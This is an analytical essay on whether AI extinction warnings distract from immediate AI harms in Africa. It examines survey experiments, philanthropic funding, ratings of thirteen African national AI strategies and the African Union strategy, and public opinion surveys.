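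Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to the ones they already face.

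### From a survey to a ministry

A survey participant can rate two dangers higher without giving anything up, but a ministry that hires one AI specialist has to choose what that person works on. In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which are closer to a forced choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

The treatment was also mild. Participants saw five headlines in early 2024, while in the weeks after Coxon's resignation the warning came from an insider and was hard to avoid. The participants were Americans and Britons recruited through a website that pays people to answer questions. Africans may start with different worries and may react differently to a danger that foreign companies are creating.

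Arvind Narayanan, an American computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype, once believed the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him saying that he was wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments came out. He distinguishes individual opinions from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, but doesn't think the coalitions have suffered either. He says campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

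Voters don't seem to care very much about AI in any form. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that large majorities may want strong rules on AI and still rank it low among public issues. Its summary, CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, adds that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, and that nearer dangers, such as losing a job, raise more concern. If that is right, extinction warnings are unlikely to have crowded out a mass movement against biased algorithms. But when few voters follow the issue, officials, companies and funders have more freedom to set the agenda, so public surveys are a poor guide to what they will do.

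### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

An analysis posted online at the end of 2023 looked for displacement outside the laboratory. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about extinction than to their critics. That spring, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed statements about the danger, and by summer critics were complaining of distraction. The author examined whether work on present harms had suffered since then.

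American policy suggested that extinction warnings had not displaced attention to immediate harms. The executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

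The British summit in November was less reassuring, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The author counted this as only weak evidence of crowding out, since governments naturally use international meetings for dangers that no country can handle alone. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms. That division of labour is reasonable for Britain, which has regulators who can take up what the summit leaves out, but it works less well for a country that has no such regulator and hoped to learn from the meeting.

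The author then used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured drove both kinds of search, and the author says that the model is wrong and the evidence weak. Prominent critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it, though critics can gain followers by attacking the same coverage that is said to draw attention away from them.

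The grants are more informative. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over what period.

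Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, as the author acknowledges, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings spread. The figures make an immediate collapse in funding for work on present harms very unlikely, but they don't cover the three years since, and the named recipients are American groups. The author doubts that the question is worth pursuing, because people who agreed on how likely and how serious each danger was would have little left to argue about. That may be true of philosophers, but an official who has to divide a budget this year can't wait for them to agree.

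### Taking the argument apart

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into steps. In their reconstruction, critics believe that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to frame AI as a problem of the future, and turns politicians towards laws about future systems. The critics then infer that these effects distract from harms happening now. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether an effect caused this way would distract anyone.

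Their answer on investment is the most relevant to Seymour. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. They think ChatGPT caused both, by attracting investors and frightening people. They add that more money for AI could pay for work on current as well as future problems.

Sceptics of the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms also doubt that the warnings gave executives their influence. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played the dangers down. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after an outcry over its biased pictures, which suggests that companies still worry about present embarrassments, even if they try to steer the conversation towards the future. As evidence that politicians still attend to present harms,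 the sceptics cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The California example is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a bill that the governor vetoes takes up months of the legislature's time, and critics say extinction warnings use up legislative time, among other things. Swoboda and colleagues also require rather a lot of proof from their opponents. Executives who get most of their influence from money can still gain a little more by warning of extinction, and critics need to show only that small gain to establish distraction.

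Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about loss of control.

Much of their evidence on public attention and funding comes from the same 2023 analysis, so the two works should not count as independent confirmation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised one of the 2023 statements on the dangers of AI. Their reasoning could still be right, but apart from the experiments, the case against the distraction claim rests on a handful of American and British examples selected by people on one side of the dispute.

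### Whether the warning reaches African audiences

Extinction warnings can displace other stories in African news only if African outlets report them. DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026) reports that journalists in both countries underexplore AI and often misunderstand it. Favourable stories are about development and social change, while unfavourable ones are about the extractive behaviour of big technology firms or about disinformation. These last two are immediate harms, and roughly the ones Seymour wants people to discuss. Editors often resist when reporters propose stories on AI, possibly because journalists fear for their own jobs, so coverage of data workers in Nairobi may be losing space to non-AI news rather than to extinction warnings.

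Nyamnjoh and Timcke found eight frames in African debates about AI, and extinction was not among them either. This suggests that before Coxon's resignation the warning was too minor a part of the public conversation to have displaced much. Some people on the continent do hear it, since TechCabal put the question directly to eight Africans in September 2026.

A better test could use the 724 online news articles on AI analysed in *AI hype through an African lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and Ndlovu, 2025). The articles came from 26 English-speaking African countries and were published between June 2022 and December 2023. The paper is about how African news media contribute to hype, but the period includes the months before and after the extinction statements of spring 2023. Researchers could check whether stories about bias, surveillance or labour became rarer as more articles mentioned extinction.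 A similar comparison for the autumn of 2026 would be even more useful, because far more people heard Coxon's warning.

Some critics in the Global South complain about investment rather than headlines. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions whether they should come first. One of its authors argues elsewhere that when wealthy parties in the North talk about existential risk, they intensify investment in the digital economy, with "colonial injustices as collaterals". The article cites Kenya as a place where misinformation was doing damage before large language models existed.

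This version of the claim could hold even if Kenyan newspapers never mentioned extinction, because the effect would come through foreign capital. But it needs evidence that fear of extinction caused the investment, and the explanation that Swoboda and colleagues prefer seems at least as good. Investors had an obvious reason to put money into AI once ChatGPT had attracted customers.

### Following the money

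Displacement should be easiest to see in the accounts of a funder that supports both AI safety and health. If its total giving stayed about the same while AI safety grants rose and health grants fell, that would be good evidence of displacement, and a memo explaining the switch would make the evidence nearly conclusive. If both kinds of grant rose, the funder might still have given more to health without the AI grants, but nobody who had been receiving health money would have lost it.

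Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the obvious funder to examine because it is a major supporter of AI safety. It gives much of its money on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving supports, with a $36 million grant, Redwood Research, where one of the three Hugging Face investigators works.

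Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion in health funding for 2026–2028, 125 times the Redwood grant. The money is for charities recommended by GiveWell, whose bednet figures Greaves and MacAskill used. Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million for 2026 and raised this to $1 billion in July. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, then announced a further $3.5 billion, of which $2 billion is for malaria.

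Much of this money should reach Africa, which had about 95% of the estimated 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024. Reid's examples include $62.6 million for more than 16 million nets in four Nigerian states, and $13.7 million to find and vaccinate children in the Congolese province of Lomami. The grantees, Malaria Consortium and VillageReach, are international organisations, so the grants don't necessarily go to African institutions even though Africans receive the nets and vaccines. Redwood is American. These examples offer little encouragement to an African university that wants to study either malaria or AI safety.

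Some money even moves from AI towards health. Coefficient Giving invests in companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity, and has promised to donate any shares it receives to a charity that buys malaria nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the funder will therefore have no financial interest in the companies, which keeps its AI policy work independent. The shares may be worth very little, and will not produce cash for some time.

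The nearest thing to displacement is a call for projects from Coefficient Giving, described in fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). It offers between $10 million and $30 million in total for projects that would improve health and incomes in a world reshaped by AI. Because the call belongs to the funder's global health programme, money that might have bought nets may instead pay for research on how AI will affect poor countries. Even $30 million would be less than 1% of the commitment to GiveWell's charities, and the call is still meant to help the poor.

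Choosing between causes is still a moral choice. If saving a life costs $5,000, the Redwood grant could have saved about 7,200 people, or somewhat fewer if the best health projects were already fully funded. People who think AI safety work achieves nothing will count those deaths against it. But money spent on one cause is always unavailable to others, and that would be true even if health spending had tripled.

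Governments have cut health budgets far more than any philanthropist has. Coefficient Giving (2026) reported in a press release that total aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, and that health aid is on course to be over 25% below its 2024 level by 2030. Since rich countries had been giving well over $100 billion a year, the 2025 fall came to more than $20 billion, equal to over 500 grants the size of Redwood's. The aid money that Naudé worried about has been cut, but AI safety groups have received nowhere near that amount.

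Coefficient Giving has responded to the cuts with a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which donor-funded health programmes to keep. Sierra Leone's health minister, Austin Demby, said his country intends to come out of the change "owning our systems outright". A minister in that position has to weigh a new office for testing frontier models against clinics that foreign donors used to pay for, and would have to do so even if nobody had warned of extinction.

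Enthusiasm for AI attracts more money than fear of it, at least in these examples. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that the Gates Foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. That is nearly 28 times the Redwood grant. It isn't clear that the tools displace health care, since they are meant to improve it, but a diagnostic assistant can't replace a nurse or a drug that a clinic has lost. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, concedes that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut.

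Seymour's complaint is about damage from AI rather than malaria, and the published figures are least helpful for testing it. To test it in Africa, someone would need to track budgets, starting before 2023, for groups that audit algorithms, defend data workers or monitor election disinformation, and ask their funders about any grants that ended. The Ford Foundation's grants are the closest match, but they stop in 2023 and went to American groups.

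The evidence may become harder to interpret over the next few years. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives. If Seymour is right that extinction warnings help keep those companies' valuations high, the warnings may also substantially increase donations for immediate needs such as bednets.

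Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, calls the current growth in Coefficient Giving's health funding "a temporary surge", meant partly to prepare charities for the new money. A fall in its health grants after 2028 therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the money went to AI safety. The funder planned for the surge to end, and the new donors may have taken over the funding, or the share sales may have raised less than expected.

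## What thirteen national AI strategies put first

In July 2026, Iluobe and Selvan compared thirteen African national AI strategies. They also read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. All thirteen strategies present AI mainly as a way to develop the country. They vary widely in how much they cover safety, and nearly all of that coverage concerns harms that are already happening.

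### Proximate and structural safety

Iluobe and Selvan sort safety concerns into two groups. One, proximate safety, covers near-term risks such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime, which come from systems already in use. For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that people had tried to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Governments can partly control such risks with domestic regulation. Politicians also notice these risks because deepfakes often depict politicians.

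Structural safety covers longer-term risks that may grow as AI becomes more capable. A few states or companies could gain too much power, people could lose the ability to oversee AI or hold their governments to account, and advanced systems could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. No country can manage these risks alone. Much of structural safety does not concern extinction, so a government could write a long chapter on the power of foreign technology companies without mentioning existential risk.

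Proximate harms can also make structural ones worse. If disinformation weakens democratic accountability, a few people can gather power more easily. Iluobe and Selvan therefore see the two kinds of safety as complementary and equally important.

They drew this distinction themselves, building on older ones, and some risks fit it badly. For example, they treat job losses as proximate, but if foreign companies automate the work that a country's call centres depend on, its labour ministry may have no way to bring that work back.

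### What the ratings show

Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full because the collection was too small and varied for software to sort reliably. They rated each strategy on its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, its tone, and how specific it was about institutions and monitoring. An "instrumental" tone means the government sees AI as a development tool that needs managing.

They used the speeches and statements to sort governments into three groups. Development champions talk about growth and say little about risk. Governance advocates put more weight on ethics and regulation, and strategic balancers combine ambitious development goals with serious discussion of governance.

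| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
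| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not rated | Not rated |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated | Not rated |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not rated | Not rated |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated | Not rated |
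| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Uganda | Not rated | Not rated | Low | Development champion |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |

All thirteen national strategies rate high on development. Nigeria hopes AI will help it become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Two strategies rate high on safety, four medium-high, one medium and six low.

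Nine countries have ratings for both their strategy and their speeches. Safety gets less attention in the speeches than in the strategy in four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), and more only in South Africa. Perhaps governments write safety chapters for specialists and foreign partners, and leave the subject out when they talk to investors or voters. This is only a guess, because there are only about three statements per government.

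The safety passages are mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's strategy has the most developed method, with a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. Iluobe and Selvan found little in the strategies about concentrated power, weakened democracy, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of frontier AI.

The governments hardly mention extinction in these documents, so extinction warnings are very unlikely to have pushed immediate harms out of them. The ratings fit the third crowding-out claim better, that enthusiasm for AI leaves too little room for safety of either kind. They don't prove it, because a government that cared less about growth might have written a shorter strategy without saying more about safety.

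### Problems with the study

Iluobe and Selvan say in their introduction that they assessed strategies from twelve countries, but they list and rate thirteen. More confusingly, some of their text conflicts with their ratings. They name Ethiopia among the countries that focus much more on adoption than on governance, yet rate its strategy medium-high on safety, above South Africa's, which they praise. They also call Nigeria intermediate but give its strategy the top rating. Most of these conflicts disappear if the text describes the speeches rather than the strategies, but they don't say that it does.

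Iluobe and Selvan report no second coder, so it is unclear whether another reader would have given the same ratings. They also don't explain where medium ends and medium-high begins. They give each document a single safety rating, so their tables don't show how much attention structural risks received. For example, Kenya's strategy identifies "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems. Iluobe and Selvan cite these in a passage on proximate risks, although they seem close to concentrated power and foreign dependence.

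Language may have affected the ratings too. Iluobe and Selvan left out some speeches and statements because of language and translation constraints. Five of the six countries with low-rated strategies have French or Arabic as an official language, so the two readers might have missed some of the discussion there. But Morocco also publishes in French and Arabic and got the top rating, so language can't be the whole explanation.

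The study doesn't compare African strategies with those from other continents. Governments everywhere probably write AI strategies largely to promote AI, and Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa isn't unique in putting adoption first. Their sample also over-represents the governments most engaged with AI. They infer that the rest of the continent probably pays even less attention to safety, which is plausible but untested.

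The broad finding probably holds despite these limitations, but the ranking of individual countries is much less certain. A second reader might move Rwanda or South Africa up or down a step, but would be unlikely to conclude that Senegal's strategy was mainly about restraint.

A good safety chapter in a national strategy also doesn't guarantee that people will use AI responsibly. Ethiopia's strategy has a medium-high rating for safety, but Tombe and Kilungu describe AI-made videos that circulated in the country after the government opened a huge dam on the Nile in September 2025. A former state minister, Birhanu Lenjiso, posted one that celebrated the dam and urged Ethiopia to acquire Eritrea's port of Assab.

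### Existential risk in the Continental AI Strategy

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments' policies and strategies give structural risks "seemingly" no attention, which is a slight exaggeration in the African Union's case. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) recommends that the AU Commission, the union's executive body, lead African participation in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The strategy lists eight actions to support that part of it, including workshops to agree common positions and a web portal for major AI events, but none of them mentions existential risk.

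The AU's one-line recommendation on existential risk is in the chapter on international cooperation. Immediate harms appear mostly in the domestic chapters, which cover bias, privacy, job losses, deepfakes and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. A single government could sensibly divide the work in roughly this way, with diplomats handling existential risk and regulators handling present harms. But there is no sign that the AU chose this division deliberately, and one line gives diplomats very little to work with.

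The strategy has fifteen action areas. Roughly eight are about adopting AI or the skills, data and investment it needs, three are about cooperation with other countries, and the remaining four are mainly about governing AI and limiting its harms. The drafters also asked for African-led research into short-, medium- and long-term risks, a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and a centre of excellence to study threats to political systems and critical infrastructure. An AU official who wanted to work on severe AI risk could use these provisions as a mandate.

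Some of the safety material came from abroad. The drafters divided the threats from generative AI into digital, political and physical ones, and credited an annex to the British government's discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI. Some of this African document's language on fraud, deepfakes and surveillance therefore seems to have come from foreign concern about advanced AI.

### Is safety a luxury good?

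Governments have an obvious reason to put development first. Africa needs about 15 million more jobs a year to keep up with its growing workforce, according to Alayande in *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy*. The African Development Bank estimates that AI could create up to 40 million jobs by 2035. That forecast is highly uncertain, but ministers can still cite it in speeches.

The habit also predates the current excitement about AI. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* links African governance of new technologies to a continent-wide wish to use technology for development. The AU's strategy presents AI as a means of leapfrogging, or skipping the slow stages of industrialisation. In Africa Is a Country, Nyamnjoh and Timcke argue that this draws attention away from debt, dependence on foreign infrastructure and the question of who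 will own the systems.

Iluobe and Selvan also consider the defence that safety is a luxury good for poor states, meaning something on which people spend a growing share of their income as they get richer. A government without enough clinics or teachers has few officials to spare, and the dangers of AI look uncertain or distant.

Tony Elumelu's remark that electricity should come before any talk of AI expresses the same frustration as the luxury-good argument, but he would postpone AI itself. Under that argument, governments could adopt AI now and postpone only the precautions. The thirteen governments have already rejected Elumelu's advice by writing AI strategies. A ministry that buys facial recognition cameras has decided not to wait for electricity before adopting AI, so it needs some other reason for delaying the safeguards.

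Iluobe and Selvan reply that many of the dangers are already here and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now. This is a good answer to the claim that all of AI safety can wait, but it doesn't show that safety is the best use of scarce money, because malaria is also a present danger. The reply is weakest where they most want governments to act, because the present harms are nearly all proximate, and governments that mention safety at all already mention those.

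For structural risks they rely on lock-in, the idea that early choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to undo. That is plausible, since a country that runs its tax office on one company's cloud will find it expensive to leave. But they don't estimate how much cheaper it would be to act now, and a government with two AI specialists could reasonably ask for that estimate.

Iluobe and Selvan also reply that optimistic talk and the influence of large technology firms help to create the apparent trade-off between safety and growth. This may explain why officials think safety slows growth, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. As evidence of the firms' influence, Iluobe and Selvan cite a general study of generative AI rather than an African case. They call the trade-off "largely artificial", which goes too far when it comes to staff time, because an official can't write rules for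 credit scoring and run a farm advice service at the same time.

Once a government has decided to spend money on AI, safety competes for funding first with the rest of the AI programme rather than with clinics. Kenya has a five-year AI budget of $1 billion, and Alayande reports that much of it is for connectivity, data centres and innovation hubs. One percent of the budget would be $10 million, enough to hire many auditors without taking money from clinics.

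The ratings don't fit the luxury-good argument very well either. South Africa has the highest income per person of the thirteen countries, yet its strategy rates below those of Ethiopia and Rwanda, which are among the poorest. Egypt is richer than most of the group and also rates low. This is weak evidence, because adding a paragraph about bias to a strategy costs a government almost nothing. If safety is a luxury, richer countries should spend more on inspectors and laboratories, but Iluobe and Selvan didn't look at spending.

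Angola shows both the appeal of the argument and its limits. *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44% of Angolans lack clean water and about 48% have limited access to electricity. Diallo and colleagues find it understandable that these needs matter more there than AI. But Angola is also one of the world's largest oil producers, and they partly blame corruption and the concentration of resources in the oil sector for leaving little for everything else.

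A national AI strategy that puts development first does not necessarily prioritise the poor. Informal work, which governments mostly neither tax nor regulate, accounts for 93% of employment in Nigeria and 84% in Kenya. Alayande finds that the AI strategies of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa contain no concrete measures to bring AI to informal workers, who may therefore gain little from them.

### Who wrote the strategies

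The AU adopted its AI strategy about five months after telling its Commission to speed up work on it. The Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, gave that instruction in mid-February 2024. An AU development agency had already called experts to Addis Ababa for five days to finish an earlier draft, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future*. The Commission held online consultations from 19 to 24 April and accepted written comments until 25 April. The ministers adopted the strategy in Accra on 18–19 July.

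Kristophina Shilongo and two civil society groups, Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, complained that the consultation came at short notice and lacked transparency. On 22 July they sent African heads of state an open letter, signed by about 45 organisations and individuals, asking for full participation in the summit that they expected to adopt the strategy. The ministers had adopted it three days earlier. Some signatories later asked the letter's organisers for a copy of the final text.

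Most of the contributors whom the African Union (AU) thanks by name are officials of the AU, regional blocs and member states. It also thanks several people from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, but thanks no technology company. The AU's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credited UNESCO with technical and financial support, while the final version mentions only technical support.

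The result clearly reflects UNESCO's interests. One of its fifteen action areas covers information integrity and media literacy, a UNESCO speciality. The document recommends UNESCO's online course to officials, its ethical impact assessment to regulators, and the annual Global Media and Information Literacy Week to everyone. The AU would surely have written about disinformation without UNESCO's help, but it probably would not have named the course.

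Foreign organisations have helped with national strategies too. Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye's *AI policies in Africa* (UCD, 2025) summarises a study of how Rwanda and Ghana wrote theirs. Rwanda developed its policy through consultations that included its technology ministry, its space agency, the non-governmental organisation The Future Society, and FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development agency GIZ. Ghana's communications ministry held workshops with start-ups, academics, telecom companies and public bodies. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* reports that GIZ and UN bodies supported the consultations in Ghana and Kenya.

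Kwarkye concludes that writing AI policy is deeply political rather than neutral or technical. He describes Rwanda as defensive towards the big technology powers and says it works with partners that let it follow its own policy. He calls Ghana accommodating because it sees partnerships as the start of innovation. Rwanda and Ghana both worked with GIZ but reached quite different positions, so the donor can't have dictated the outcome.

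Donors may have drawn attention to safety. Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the AU all had documented foreign help and have medium-high safety ratings. Rwanda's policy reflects UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. The pattern could be a coincidence, since the low-rated countries may have had foreign help that these accounts don't cover. But it doesn't support the idea that outsiders in general persuade African governments to ignore safety. UNESCO and GIZ seem to have encouraged attention to the proximate kind of safety, and their influence might help explain why the structural kind is so rare.

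Donors can be closely involved in preparing a national strategy. In Gabon, officials and development partners recently reviewed a draft strategy for 2026–2030 together, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*. A government that needs foreign money to carry out its plan has an incentive to include what the donor likes to fund.

There is less evidence about companies' influence. ICTworks' *How African Governments Can Create Effective Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2025), which summarises an analysis of the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, warns that the current approach risks serving mainly large technology companies and political interests. Ghana's telecom companies attended the workshops, but that doesn't show that they influenced the strategy. To show that a company changed a strategy, someone would need to compare the drafts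 from before and after it made its case.

Companies are much more visible once a strategy exists and needs money. Microsoft has a partnership with Nigeria to train a million people in AI skills, and Huawei has worked with a Tunisian computing centre on cloud infrastructure. A company gains customers by training people to use AI, but has no such reason to pay for a regulator to audit its products. Company funding may therefore shift a balanced strategy towards adoption, even if no lobbyist saw the draft.

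Rankings may be another source of pressure. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, scores governments on their readiness for AI, and Diallo and colleagues say that such assessments help drive national strategy. They object that the rankings undercount African progress, for example by giving countries without data a zero on one measure of open data. But the new indicators they propose are also mostly about infrastructure, speed of adoption and economic context, and cover risk mainly through data protection and AI legislation. One of the paper's lead authors works at Meta, though its criticism of the rankings could still be right, and much of the research on African AI policy shares its concern with readiness.

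### Budgets, programmes and laws

In its section on raising money for the Continental AI Strategy, the AU says that African governments and companies should be the main investors in African AI, and it asks partners abroad for finance and technical help. The section gives no figure.

Egypt's national strategy has a budget of $318 million, according to Diallo and colleagues, though the money is for digital transformation projects in general. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) ranks Egypt and Ethiopia as the continent's leaders in AI policy maturity, citing their national councils, measurable milestones and growing investment. Iluobe and Selvan rate Egypt's strategy low on safety, so a government can be good at carrying out a plan that barely addresses risk.

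Governments most often deliver training. Alayande cites the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that governments support more programmes in AI literacy, retraining and skills for public servants than in any other area. Nigeria's flagship scheme aims to teach digital skills, including AI, to 3 million people and has had over 135,000 participants, about 4.5% of the target. Training helps with safety if some trainees learn to test systems, but none of the participation figures measure how many do.

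The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* draws on a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 for senior officials from twelve African countries. Most of these countries have data protection authorities, telecoms regulators or similar bodies that could oversee AI, but few of their staff can assess AI-specific risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggests that governments with little capacity may do better to enforce the laws they have than to create new institutions. This advice is sensible for biased credit scoring but almost no help with an AI system that escapes its developer's control in another country, because an African data protection authority has no remedy for that.

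French and British aid agencies organised the workshop with the OECD, and its panels covered agriculture, language models and regulation. Rich countries that discuss catastrophic risk at their own summits evidently raise different subjects in Nairobi, though the officials may well have preferred those subjects.

The AU counted six countries with stand-alone strategies in July 2024. The OECD's list from April 2026 has seventeen, though it includes Lesotho, which also appears among the countries still working on one. South Africa is on the list only with a policy framework, and Morocco isn't on it. Iluobe and Selvan call only these two countries' tone cautious, so the most cautious documents in their study may also be among the least official.

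CNTI's *Sub-Saharan Africa* counts fourteen countries in the region that adopted AI strategies or policies between January 2022 and June 2025, but finds no AI legislation from the same period, though Namibia was reportedly drafting a bill. The Continental AI Strategy can't substitute for national laws because it doesn't bind member states. Even a binding AU agreement can take years to come into force. The union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took effect only in June 2023.

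The AU planned to spend 2025 and 2026 setting up governance frameworks and raising money, review progress in 2027, and begin its core projects in 2028. That timetable might suit a farm advice programme, but it looks slow for a technology whose developers talk about superintelligence within a few years. National governments have also had delays.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited didn't exist. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the references as AI hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions by a language model. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal sixteen days after publication. Fabricated references are a fairly ordinary immediate harm from AI, and they had stopped the country's main attempt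 to govern it.

The draft had also included a principle of intergenerational equity, under which AI should serve the well-being of current and future generations (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). An official says the public will not see a new version before March 2027 (Whitehead, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026).

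## What people in African countries say worries them

African governments put development first in their AI strategies, and surveys suggest that many of their citizens would too. Africans who have an opinion about AI often hope it will help them learn or find work, but they also worry about losing jobs, scams and losing control of their data. One international poll recorded fear of AI escaping human control, but none of the pollsters discussed here reports asking Africans to compare the risk of extinction with the need for clinics, schools or jobs.

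Four surveys are the most useful. The Ichikowitz Family Foundation's *African Youth Survey 2026* (2026) covers national and continental problems in general. The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) describes a survey by South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, which included questions on AI from a think tank, the Global Center on AI Governance. The charity Restless Development ran a youth survey on AI with Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini described it in an article carried by allAfrica (2026) and the technology site Stuff. The fourth is a poll by the London consultancy Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) summarised in June.

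| Survey | People | African countries | Leading worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Youth Survey, 2026 | 4,901 aged 18–24 | 16 | Jobs and corruption, among problems of every kind |
| South African survey, 2025 | Over 3,000 aged over 16 | South Africa | Job losses and scams |
| Youth AI survey, 2026 | 1,864 aged 18–35 | 8, plus India, Nepal and Britain | Data ownership and the power of AI companies, among daily users |
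| Public First, 2026 | Over 18,000 | Nigeria and South Africa, out of 15 countries | Job losses, loss of human control and misuse, in all countries together |

### Jobs come before AI

Public First also asked about concerns other than AI, but the African Youth Survey is more informative about priorities in Africa. Creating well-paid jobs and reducing corruption tied for first among the things young people said Africa needs to progress. They said the rising cost of living had affected them more than anything else in the past five years, and they saw unemployment and poverty as the biggest threat to their communities' safety. None of the survey's five chapters is about AI.

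Health comes up mainly in connection with foreign aid. Just under half of the respondents expected the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, to hurt their country, and they thought health care and disease prevention would suffer most.

Interviewers spoke to about 300 people in each country, face to face and in local languages. With samples this small, a national percentage could easily be six points too high or too low. The interviewers also worked in only three locations per country, so they probably missed many remote communities.

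Priorities can also change quickly. Between 2024 and 2026, concern about employment among young people fell by 44 percentage points in Ethiopia, 41 in Zambia, 34 in Ghana and 31 in Nigeria, according to the Ichikowitz Family Foundation. Some of that may be sampling error, but a five-year budget based on the 2024 answers would no longer match young people's concerns.

Afrobarometer, a research network that polls adults across the continent, asks people to describe in their own words the problems their government should address. Unemployment and health regularly come near the top. People are less likely to mention AI risk of any kind in response to an open question like this than if they were asked about it directly.

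A government may have good reason to act on a problem that ranks low in surveys. Governments inspect aircraft, for example, though few voters anywhere would name aviation safety as a national problem. The surveys are better evidence of what a minister could defend in public, and it would be hard to defend taking money from job creation to study frontier AI.

### Many people have no settled view

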